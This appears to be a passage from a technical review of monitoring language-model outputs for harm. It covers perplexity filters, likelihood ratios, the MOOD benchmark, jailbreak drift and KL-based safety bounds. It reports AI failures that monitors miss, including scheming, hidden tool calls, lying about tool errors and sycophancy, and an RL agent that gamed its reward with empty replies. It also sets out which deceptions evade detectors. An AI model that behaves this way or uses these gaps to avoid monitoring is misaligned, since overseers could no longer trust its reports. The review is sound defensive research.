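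They also argue that the image results come from errors in the models. Nobody would expect a house number among the CIFAR-10 photographs, so a perfect model would give it a probability of zero. A tiny error can be enough to produce such results. Suppose a model should spread its probability evenly over a million images, but mistakenly gives 1% of it to 10,000 images that never occur. Each of these is then slightly more probable than each real image, but the model's average surprisal on real images is only 0.01 nats too high, so training it to predict the data does little to correct the error.

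Even a perfect density model might not reliably detect anomalies. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that density depends on how the data are represented. Density is probability per unit of scale, so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there without changing the data. With the right transformation, every point has the same density, so no density threshold can separate normal from abnormal.

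This proof doesn't apply to tokens, because they are discrete and relabelling them leaves their probabilities unchanged. But the probability of an output still depends on what counts as one outcome. For example, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are each less probable than the answer they both express.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no test based on a single score beats chance against every possible alternative, because for any such score, some other source produces the same distribution of scores. An operator therefore has to decide which alternatives the monitor should detect.

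### Comparing two models

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations of a text by dividing its probability under one model by its probability under another. If both models are correct, no other score has higher recall at the same false positive rate (the Neyman-Pearson lemma).

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suspected that features irrelevant to the content dominated the probabilities. For a model trained on pictures of clothing, an image's probability depended mostly on how much of it was empty background, and images of handwritten digits are largely background. They therefore trained a second model on copies of the training images with some pixels, typically 10% to 20%, randomly changed. These changes destroy much of the content but keep general features such as the amount of background. Those features affect both models' probabilities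 about equally, so dividing the first model's probability by the second's largely cancels them out.

The AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996 for distinguishing clothing from digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. It rose only from 0.626 to 0.755 for distinguishing known bacteria from newly discovered ones by short DNA sequences. Ren and colleagues used a different set of unfamiliar data to choose how many pixels or DNA letters to change, but they report that simulated unfamiliar data can be used instead if no real examples are available.

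For text, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. Suppose an operator has fine-tuned a model on a bank's support conversations. One text has a total surprisal of 200 nats under the fine-tuned model and 260 under the base model. A second text has 150 under the fine-tuned model and 140 under the base model. The second text is more probable than the first under the fine-tuned model, but it is more likely to come from a source other than the bank's support conversations, because the base model predicts it better than the fine-tuned model does.

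The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Probability alone | Ratio to base model | Ratio to a model trained on spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 | – |
| Discussion posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 | – |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
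| Ordinary text messages | Spam messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

On text messages, the ratio to the base model did worse than probability alone. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues note that spam messages often contain deliberate misspellings to evade filters, so a model of general language fits them poorly. When they replaced the base model with one trained on spam, the ratio separated the two groups almost perfectly. The choice of comparison model therefore matters at least as much as the decision to use a ratio.

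A plain surprisal threshold also assumes an alternative distribution that gives every input the same probability. Zhang and Wischik explain that the threshold is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test against this distribution. For texts of a given length, the distribution amounts to drawing tokens uniformly at random. This helps explain why perplexity filters catch gibberish suffixes, which resemble random tokens, but miss jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences.

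### From unfamiliar to dangerous

Even a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs would not be a test for harm. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulates such a test for image classifiers by using the true labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. The classifiers still made errors on the familiar images. For some kinds of unfamiliar image, the test also rejected many images that the classifiers had identified correctly.

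To estimate danger, the two sources in the ratio have to be safe and harmful outputs. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an output $x$ is harmful:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{safe} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{harmful})}{P(x \mid \text{safe})}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how common harmful outputs are. Surprisal under a safe baseline measures only the last denominator. In the invented example below, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000.

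| Output | Probability if safe | Surprisal if safe | Probability if harmful | Ratio | Posterior odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1 to 10 million |
| B | 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 1 in a thousand | 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| C | 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 to 1,000 |

A and B have the same surprisal, so a surprisal threshold flags both or neither, although the odds of harm are a million times higher for B. A might be a harmless answer about an obscure dialect, and B part of a working attack on a computer system. C is 10,000 times as probable as A under the safe baseline, so a detector that flags the most surprising outputs first would flag A before C, even though the odds of harm are 10,000 times higher for C.

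The prior odds matter just as much. At prior odds of 1 to 10,000, B is still probably safe, since only about 1 in 11 outputs like it would be harmful. If harmful outputs were a hundred times more common, B's posterior odds of being harmful would be 10 to 1. Whether an output is worth reviewing also depends on how severe the harm would be, which these probabilities don't measure.

In practice, an operator can't know a text's probability under every harmful source. They can estimate it with a model trained on known harmful outputs, or use a safety classifier trained on labelled examples to estimate the odds of harm directly. Both methods depend on their training examples. If A belonged to a new kind of harm that the examples didn't cover, the estimate of one in a billion could be far too low, and A's small ratio would be falsely reassuring.

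### The case for surprisal

Surprisal needs no examples of harm, so it can flag unusual outputs of a kind that nobody anticipated. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, make the best case for using it this way. Instead of asking whether a surprisal is high in absolute terms, they ask how often the baseline produces one at least as high. If $S$ is the surprisal of a random observation from the baseline, the score of an observation with surprisal $s$ is

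$$p = \Pr(S \ge s)$$

The observation counts as an anomaly if $p$ is below a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 0.01. If nothing has changed since the baseline, the false positive rate is at most about $\alpha$.

This solves the problem with the bridge deal. All deals have the same surprisal, so $p$ is 1 for each and none is an anomaly. In the Canberra example, Sydney has a $p$ of 0.30, because the model produces Sydney or something less likely 30% of the time. But the sequence of 100 heads also has a $p$ of 1, because every sequence is at least as surprising. An operator who wants to catch abnormally low surprisals therefore needs a second test.

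The simplest way to estimate $p$ is to count. If 3 of 1,000 validation responses have a surprisal at least as high as the new response's, $p$ is about 0.003. Hyndman and Frazier also fit a curve to the largest surprisals, which allows estimates beyond the highest value observed. Both methods can work even if the probabilities come from a wrong model. In one experiment, they drew 1,000 values from a normal distribution but calculated the surprisals with a heavier-tailed one, and the estimates of $p$ were still accurate.

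For the counting method, the model only has to rank the most surprising observations in the right order. It can fail to do so if, for example, the data have two peaks and the model assumes one. The sample size also limits precision. With 1,000 validation responses, their 95% guarantee allows an error of up to 0.043 in either direction, more than four times an $\alpha$ of 0.01. (The guarantee covers the whole tail at once. At a single point where the true $p$ is 0.01, the standard error is only about 0.003.)

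The surprisal of a language model's output is conditional on the prompt. Hyndman and Frazier note that a conditional surprisal can be high either because the outcome is unusual given its conditions or because the conditions are unusual and the model handles them badly. A sensible answer to a strange question can therefore trigger an alarm. If users start asking harmless questions unlike those used in validation, the false positive rate can rise well above $\alpha$.

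Hyndman and Frazier define an anomaly as an observation with unusually low probability, and they do not claim that anomalies are harmful. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, a service that produces 10,000 responses a day would get about 100 alarms a day even if every response were safe. If harmful responses have the same distribution of surprisals as safe ones, the test catches 1% of the harmful responses.

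## Combining improbability scores with safety classifiers

A safety classifier can miss new kinds of harm, and an improbability score flags harmless but unusual text, so an operator can run both in the hope that each makes up for the other's weakness.

This is difficult to test because published classifiers have already learned from most known kinds of harm, and any new kind that researchers collect will soon be in the training data too. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using classifiers trained for the study on deliberately restricted data. Its benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

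### Seven unseen kinds of failure

The classifiers learned from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. A language model wrote the replies, with instructions to be more or less harmful, and another model judged how harmful they were. The test conversations show seven kinds of failure that the team kept out of this training set:

- **Jailbreaks.** The assistant answers a harmful request that the user has disguised.
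- **Concealed tool errors.** The assistant reports success after a tool has failed, or pretends to have a tool that it lacks.
- **Hidden tool calls.** It takes an extra action, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger, and doesn't mention it.
- **Insecure code.** It writes a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming.** Its visible reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without arousing suspicion.
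- **Extreme sycophancy.** It flatters the user and agrees with them regardless of the facts.
- **Controlling replies.** It subtly steers the user towards behaviour that will hurt them.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to check whether any of these had slipped into the training data. It found matches in at most 4% of training conversations for six of the kinds, and in 7.8% for controlling replies. They attribute most of the matches to the model's mistakes. But the classifier also detected controlling replies best, so these may have been more familiar to it than the other kinds.

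Each monitor's threshold is the score that 1% of the 2,160 safe conversations, or about 22, exceed. These safe conversations resemble the training data.

### Adding the two scores

The main classifier is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The perplexity score comes from another copy of Gemma, which the team trained to predict safe conversations. They combine the scores with a weighted sum:

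$$S(x) = S_{\text{classifier}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They use the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't lower recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and they don't use the seven unseen kinds to choose it.

The second improbability score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the model's internal activations are. If $a$ is the vector of activations for a conversation, $\mu$ the average vector for safe conversations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the distance is

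$$d(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are 1 above average, the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03. If one is 1 above average and the other is 1 below, the distance is 4.47, although neither activation is unusual by itself.

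This is a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which searches for outputs that a model produces through unusual internal activity, even if the text looks normal. The distance shows that the activity is unusual, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

A weighted sum lets a large enough distance override the classifier. Suppose the weight on distance, $\lambda$, is 0.02 and the threshold is 3.2. A jailbreak with a classifier score of 1.6 and a distance of 90 totals 3.4, so the monitor flags it. The monitor also flags a conversation that the classifier rates as very safe, at −3, if its distance is 400, because the total is 5.

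### What the improbability scores added

The table gives recall at the 1% false positive rate. The last row gives the share of harmless Swahili conversations that each monitor flagged.

| Test set | Classifier | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
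| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Concealed tool errors | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average recall | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless Swahili, flagged | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On just the seven unseen kinds, recall rises from 31.3% with the classifier alone to 39.2% with both scores.

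Perplexity helped most with jailbreaks and sycophancy. A flattering reply contains many slightly unusual words, which together raise the average improbability per token. Deception about tools may involve only a few odd tokens, which barely change the average, just as a short gibberish suffix barely changes the average of a long prompt.

The lie may also be an ordinary sentence. In one MOOD example, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready, which would be a normal response if the tool had worked.

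Mahalanobis distance did somewhat better on the tool conversations, but its recall on hidden tool calls was still only 8.5%. Adding perplexity lowered that recall to 2.2%.

Labelled examples of a related failure helped far more. When Feng and colleagues added the hidden tool calls to the classifier's training data, its recall on concealed tool errors rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Training on all six other kinds of failure gave a recall of 30.7%. The same approach raised recall on scheming from 37.1% to 81.6%, but recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%, so training on more varied examples doesn't reliably help a classifier detect a new kind of failure.

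The gain from the improbability scores also varies by model. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, adding both scores raised average recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%. The team suspects that poor training settings for that model limited the gain. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both scores reached 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter classifier alone. But the smallest Gemma with both scores reached only 34.8%, well below the largest Gemma classifier.

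The advantage of Mahalanobis distance depends on which activations it is computed from. The 44.8% comes from the classifier's activations at the last token. Five alternatives, such as averaging over all tokens or using the model before safety training, gave 39.3% to 40.6%, barely above the classifier alone. The team compared these options on the same test sets, so the 44.8% may be slightly too high.

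The gain also shrinks at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, combining the two scores raised recall from 33.7% to 35.5%. That is discouraging for large services, which need very low false positive rates.

### Harmless Swahili

The Swahili conversations are machine translations of safe ones from the familiar test set. The classifier flagged none of them, but the monitor flagged almost all of them when it used Mahalanobis distance. The 1% false positive rate thus applies only to traffic like the data used to set the threshold.

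Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis score cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can have a large effect because the covariance matrix is sensitive to extreme points. Suppose 40,000 safe conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units away in that direction. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about 6, which reduces their Mahalanobis distance from 100 to about 41.

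The same change would make harmful Swahili conversations look less unusual. MOOD contains none, so the results don't show whether the repaired monitor would still catch them. They also don't show whether the classifier's 0% comes from distinguishing harmful Swahili conversations from safe ones or from labeling everything in Swahili safe.

A less drastic option is to prompt a language model to state how certain it is about a conversation's safety, and add that certainty to the classifier's score. This raised average recall to 41.2% and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, but it slightly lowered recall on the smallest Qwen model.

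### Stable results in 14 languages

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite result in *Trust The Typical*. Their detector, T3, applies the typical sets described in the previous section by learning only from safe prompts and flagging departures from them. Although they describe the training text as English, one version's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 for toxic prompts in 14 languages.

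T3 uses sentence embeddings rather than token probabilities. Three embedding models each turn a prompt into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. For each vector, T3 computes four measures of how well the prompt fits among stored safe prompts. Two record whether the prompt falls inside any safe prompt's neighbourhood, and inside how many. The other two count the safe prompts inside a neighbourhood around the new prompt, which extends to the nearest other test prompts. A statistical model of these 12 numbers then gives the score.

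T3's stable AUROC across languages doesn't establish that it has few false alarms on harmless Japanese prompts. Its test compares harmful prompts in each language with safe prompts from one general collection, OpenAssistant. If those safe prompts are mostly English, a detector that flagged every Japanese prompt would do very well on Japanese. MOOD measures how often a monitor flags harmless Swahili, a language that T3's test doesn't include. Embeddings that work across languages could well make T3 less sensitive to a change of language than MOOD's Mahalanobis score, but these results don't show whether they do.

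Some of the English results have a similar problem. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial moderation service. But the safe prompts were mostly instructions and questions for an assistant, so T3 may partly be distinguishing tweets from instructions. On the harmful questions in BeaverTails, T3's AUROC was 0.61 to 0.73, below the 0.85 of DuoGuard, a trained classifier.

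T3's low false positive rates also depend heavily on the two measures that use other test prompts. Without them, the rate at 95% recall was 21% to 35% on four datasets, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% with all four measures. If a test batch contains many harmful prompts, the nearest neighbours of each one are probably also harmful, so its neighbourhood is small and includes few safe prompts. In real traffic, a rare harmful prompt would have mostly safe neighbours, and this difference could shrink.

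Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that T3 fails when safe and harmful text overlap. They tried to separate preferred from rejected replies in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about assistant replies, and no method did much better than chance. Many "safe" replies contained profanity, and the two groups had nearly identical embeddings. For such cases, they suggest screening first with T3 and then with a model that reasons about the user's intent.

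### Calling the classifier only when needed

Gating uses a score that takes little compute to decide which prompts go to a classifier that takes more. This saves computing time, but unlike MOOD's weighted sum, it flags a prompt only if the gate sends it on and the classifier then labels it unsafe. Gating can therefore remove some of the classifier's false alarms, but it can't catch an attack that the classifier would miss.

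Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their change-point detector, which adds up unusually high entropies along a prompt, to gate two versions of the Llama Guard classifier. The test stream had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks.

| Classifier | F1 alone | F1 with gate | Calls saved | Calls saved by windowed perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 42.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 33.8% | 13.5% |

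At 0.55 seconds per prompt, Llama Guard 1 would need about 2.6 hours to process the whole stream one prompt at a time. The gate would cut that by a little over an hour.

The savings of 42.2% and 33.8% are the largest among thresholds whose F1 rounds to the best value. At the thresholds with the highest exact F1, the savings were 22.3% and 16.7%. An operator who has to choose a threshold before seeing the labels may save less or lose some accuracy.

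F1 can also rise even when a system misses more attacks. Llama Guard 1 alone had a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.77, so it caught about 615 attacks. A gated system with a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.83 would have a slightly higher F1 of 0.82 but would miss about 29 more attacks. An operator should therefore check recall separately before using a gate.

The benign prompts in this stream had unusually high perplexity, which makes this a hard test for windowed perplexity. The sampling method also excluded Swahili and Finnish because the tokeniser splits them in a way that produces extreme values. A service with users in those languages might save much less, since their harmless prompts could pass through the gate to the classifier.

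Gating on perplexity can also miss attacks that look ordinary. The role-play jailbreaks in an earlier section passed every perplexity threshold, so they would never reach the classifier, even if it could recognise them.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks made up 4.2% of Alshaalan and Rodrigues's stream, but serious harm may be much rarer in ordinary traffic. Suppose a service has a million conversations and one in 10,000 is harmful. MOOD's best combination, with 45.7% recall and a 1% false positive rate, gives:

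| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 46 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only about one alarm in 220 is real. The classifier alone would catch 39 of the harmful conversations with the same number of false alarms, so the improbability scores add about seven true alarms per million conversations.

The figure of 46 also depends on the harmful conversations having the same mix as MOOD's test sets, with each set weighted equally. If all 100 involved concealed tool errors, for which recall is 0.7%, the monitor would probably catch one or none.

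Unfamiliar but harmless traffic increases the number of false alarms. If 1% of the conversations (10,000) were in Swahili, the monitor would flag about 9,800 of them, nearly doubling the total number of alarms.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 22,000 for half the alarms to be real at the same recall. MOOD is too small to measure that rate, because its 2,160 safe conversations would trigger only 0.1 false alarms on average.

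Another option is to run a second, more careful check on the flagged conversations. If it caught 90% of the harmful ones and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 41 true and 100 false alarms would remain, so roughly three in ten would be real. This estimate is optimistic because the second check may misclassify the same conversations as the first monitor for the same reasons, particularly if both models were trained on similar examples.

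### Keeping up with changing traffic

When users start asking different questions, an operator can recalibrate the monitor by choosing a new threshold from recent traffic. For example, the operator could set it each week so that 1% of the previous week's conversations score above it. If harm is rare, nearly all of that week's traffic is harmless, so the operator doesn't need to label it.

Flagging a fixed share of traffic can fail during an attack. If an attack campaign makes up 2% of the traffic and its prompts get the highest scores, a threshold that flags the top 1% misses half of those prompts. Setting the threshold on a sample that people have checked is safer, even if the sample is small.

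A new threshold also can't help a detector recognise attacks that have changed. To study this problem in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real users. The team simulated most of the jailbreaks by sampling 76 published templates according to their popularity on a website at the time and adding a harmful request to each.

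A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week, using its own predictions as labels. This reduced the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with the true labels did no better.

Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's classifier still detected most of the new ones, so its labels were nearly all correct. Self-training also needed enough labelled data at the start. With only one week of it, the self-trained classifier had a recall of 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate, slightly below the 98.0% of a classifier that the team never retrained.

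Retraining only on the half of the prompts that the classifier was least sure about lowered recall from 99.8% to 97.8%, again below the classifier's recall without retraining. An operator who wants the classifier to learn from uncertain cases should therefore have people label them.

The retrained classifier was much worse at detecting attacks unlike those in the data. Of the prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 14% of those from GCG, the program that writes gibberish suffixes, and 10% of those from AutoDAN. If such attacks entered the traffic, self-training could label them as safe and make the classifier even worse at detecting them.

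Piet and colleagues built a second detector, called active monitoring, for new attacks. It starts with prompts that led to harmful replies, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If a small test model's replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the detector raises an alarm. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones, with a false positive rate of 1% on harmless prompts. That rate is too high for automatic retraining, but analysts could review the alarms and add confirmed attacks to the classifier's training data.

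## Rare harmful outputs that a validation baseline does not rule out

Monitoring matters partly because validation may not show that a system almost never produces harmful outputs, even when testing finds none. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials, and it applies only to inputs like those in the test.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose each response has the same unknown probability $p$ of being harmful, and $n$ independent trials produce no harmful response. The chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

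$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 10,000 trials produce no harmful responses, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 harmful responses per billion similar queries. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 10,000 trials are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one per billion queries would take three billion trials without a harmful response.

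The calculation also assumes that the operator recognises every harmful response. A classifier with 50% recall doubles the bound. At the 0.7% recall that MOOD's combined monitor achieved on concealed tool errors, the bound rises to about 4%.

Testing each query once can also be misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When always choosing the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Some of these answers may have been safe but mislabelled by the judge that classified them. If the judge had a 1 in 10,000 chance of mislabelling each safe answer, about 63% of requests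 would have at least one false alarm after 10,000 samples.

### How much harm a small divergence can hide

An operator might take comfort from a small KL divergence between production and the baseline instead. Suppose harmful responses had a probability of $q$ = one in a million at validation and now have a probability of $p$ = 1%. Sorting all responses into harmful and harmless leaves two outcomes, and the KL is

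$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} = 0.0921 - 0.0099 \approx 0.082 \text{ nats}$$

This is also the lowest possible KL for the distribution over whole responses. The full KL adds two terms, one for changes among the harmful responses and one for changes among the harmless ones. Both terms are zero if the model produces harmful responses more often but the relative probabilities within each group stay the same. A KL of 0.082 nats is therefore compatible with harmful responses becoming 10,000 times more common.

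| Harm rate in production, from a baseline of one in a million | Lowest possible KL |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000014 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0059 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats |
| 1 in 10 | 1.06 nats |

A total of 0.082 nats over a 300-token response averages less than 0.0003 nats per token. An operator who accepts an average of 0.01 nats per token accepts 3 nats over the same response, which would allow a harm rate of about 26%.

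The operator could detect the rise to 1% by counting harmful responses directly, since a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten, but this requires an accurate way to recognise them. If a classifier has 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the share of responses it flags rises only from 1.0% to 1.5%.

KL is much more sensitive to text that the baseline model would practically never write. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that would get a high score from a reward model, which rates the quality of text. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2. A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats from Llama 2, over 160 times the 0.082 above. Harm in ordinary sentences is harder to detect with KL, as it is with perplexity filters.

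### Closeness to a trusted model

Developers have also relied on KL during training. In reinforcement learning, the reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the developer wants, so many training recipes penalize the model's KL from a base model trained to imitate people. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the base model won't do anything those people would never do.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping a fine-tuned model close to a base model that imitates a trusted person doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the person. Suppose the person never takes some harmful action, but the base model gives it a probability of one in a million because its training data can't rule it out. The KL divergence of the person from the base model is only a millionth of a nat, so the imitation looks almost perfect. A fine-tuned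 model identical to the base model has a KL divergence of zero from the base model but an infinite one from the person, because it could take the harmful action.

Reinforcement learning can then amplify such an action if it earns a high reward. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal predictor that uses every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. They prove that when something unprecedented happens, this predictor still gives some probability to the person whose behaviour it predicts now acting quite differently, with the most weight on simple new behaviours. If it takes $\Delta$ extra bits to describe the event and the new behaviour, the predictor gives that behaviour a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. An agent can then adopt the behaviour with a KL divergence from the predictor of at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats. For 20 bits that is about 14 nats in total, however long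 the behaviour lasts. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

The team tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. One copy played a student, and an agent trained from another copy played a teacher. The agent's reward was a sentiment model's score of how positive the student's replies were. The team capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

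The agent learned to send empty replies. The student tended to respond with silence, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies, and later ones added little. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's transcripts to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

With ten nats of KL divergence, an agent can always do something that the base model does in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent like this. In longer conversations with the same total KL, the agent was silent at least as often, although the average KL per token was lower. The experiment doesn't confirm the theorem, since Mixtral isn't an ideal predictor and silence is a harmless failure.

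Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the base model imitates the person perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out any action whose baseline probability is zero. But softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so this protection applies only if the program removes some tokens before sampling.

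As a remedy, they propose an imitator that considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible models is correct, a small KL from this imitator does imply a small KL from the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

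In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan stops working when people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another pointed out that normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe. The original poster of another thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suggested that training methods which change a model's behaviour only slightly at each step make very unexpected solutions less likely. A commenter replied that the KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural, so a model can still write well-formed paragraphs that lead to cheating on its task. Both could be right, since a penalty can make strange plans rarer without ruling them out.

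The penalty is also becoming less common. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the 2026 training recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty to a reference model. A model trained with reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to its starting model even without the penalty, but an operator can't assume that a current model was trained with one.

### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

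Researchers have developed several ways to estimate rare harm without running billions of trials. Most use importance sampling, which draws from a second distribution $q$ where the event is common and corrects for the difference. If $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 otherwise, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

Suppose an altered model produces harmful responses 10% of the time, and each is 100,000 times as likely as it is under the original model. Out of 1,000 samples, about 100 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/100,000. Dividing the sum of these weights by 1,000 gives an estimated harm rate of one in a million for the original model. If the altered model almost never produces some kind of harm that the original can produce, the estimate will usually be too low. On the rare occasions when it does appear, its huge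 weight makes the estimate far too high.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice when the input consisted of tokens drawn independently from a fixed list, such as English words in no sensible order. They used about 4.3 billion runs of three very small models to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,500 runs.

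The study's importance sampling methods searched for inputs that raised the target token's logit. Its main alternative extrapolates from the activations that determine the logits. It splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,500 runs provide 4.3 billion artificial vectors. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than plain sampling. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event, whereas extrapolation doesn't need one.

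Parulekar and Liu (2026) followed up on the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Extrapolation tended to overestimate the probabilities, because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent. Their method breaks the event into stages. If an activation has a one in ten chance of passing each of six successive thresholds, the overall probability is one in a million. Their method was less biased than extrapolation, but an operator who fears underestimates more than false alarms might still prefer extrapolation.

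Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that a model's randomly sampled response to a fixed query is harmful. They made an unsafe version of each model by steering its activations, and kept it close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities and returning to the original after the first few tokens. Reweighting the unsafe version's responses gave estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The reference values came from only 10,000 ordinary samples per query, so they can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

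In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They train the altered model to make the event more likely, and limit the training when the importance weights become unstable. The training needs a score that indicates progress towards the event, but no examples of it. For events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, such as the appearance of certain tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is counted. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were accurate to within a factor of about 16. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters, and it is much easier to define whether a token appears than whether an output is harmful.

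Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), extrapolate between two models. They take Qwen 3 4B and a version with its tendency to refuse removed, and blend their logits:

$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{altered}}$$

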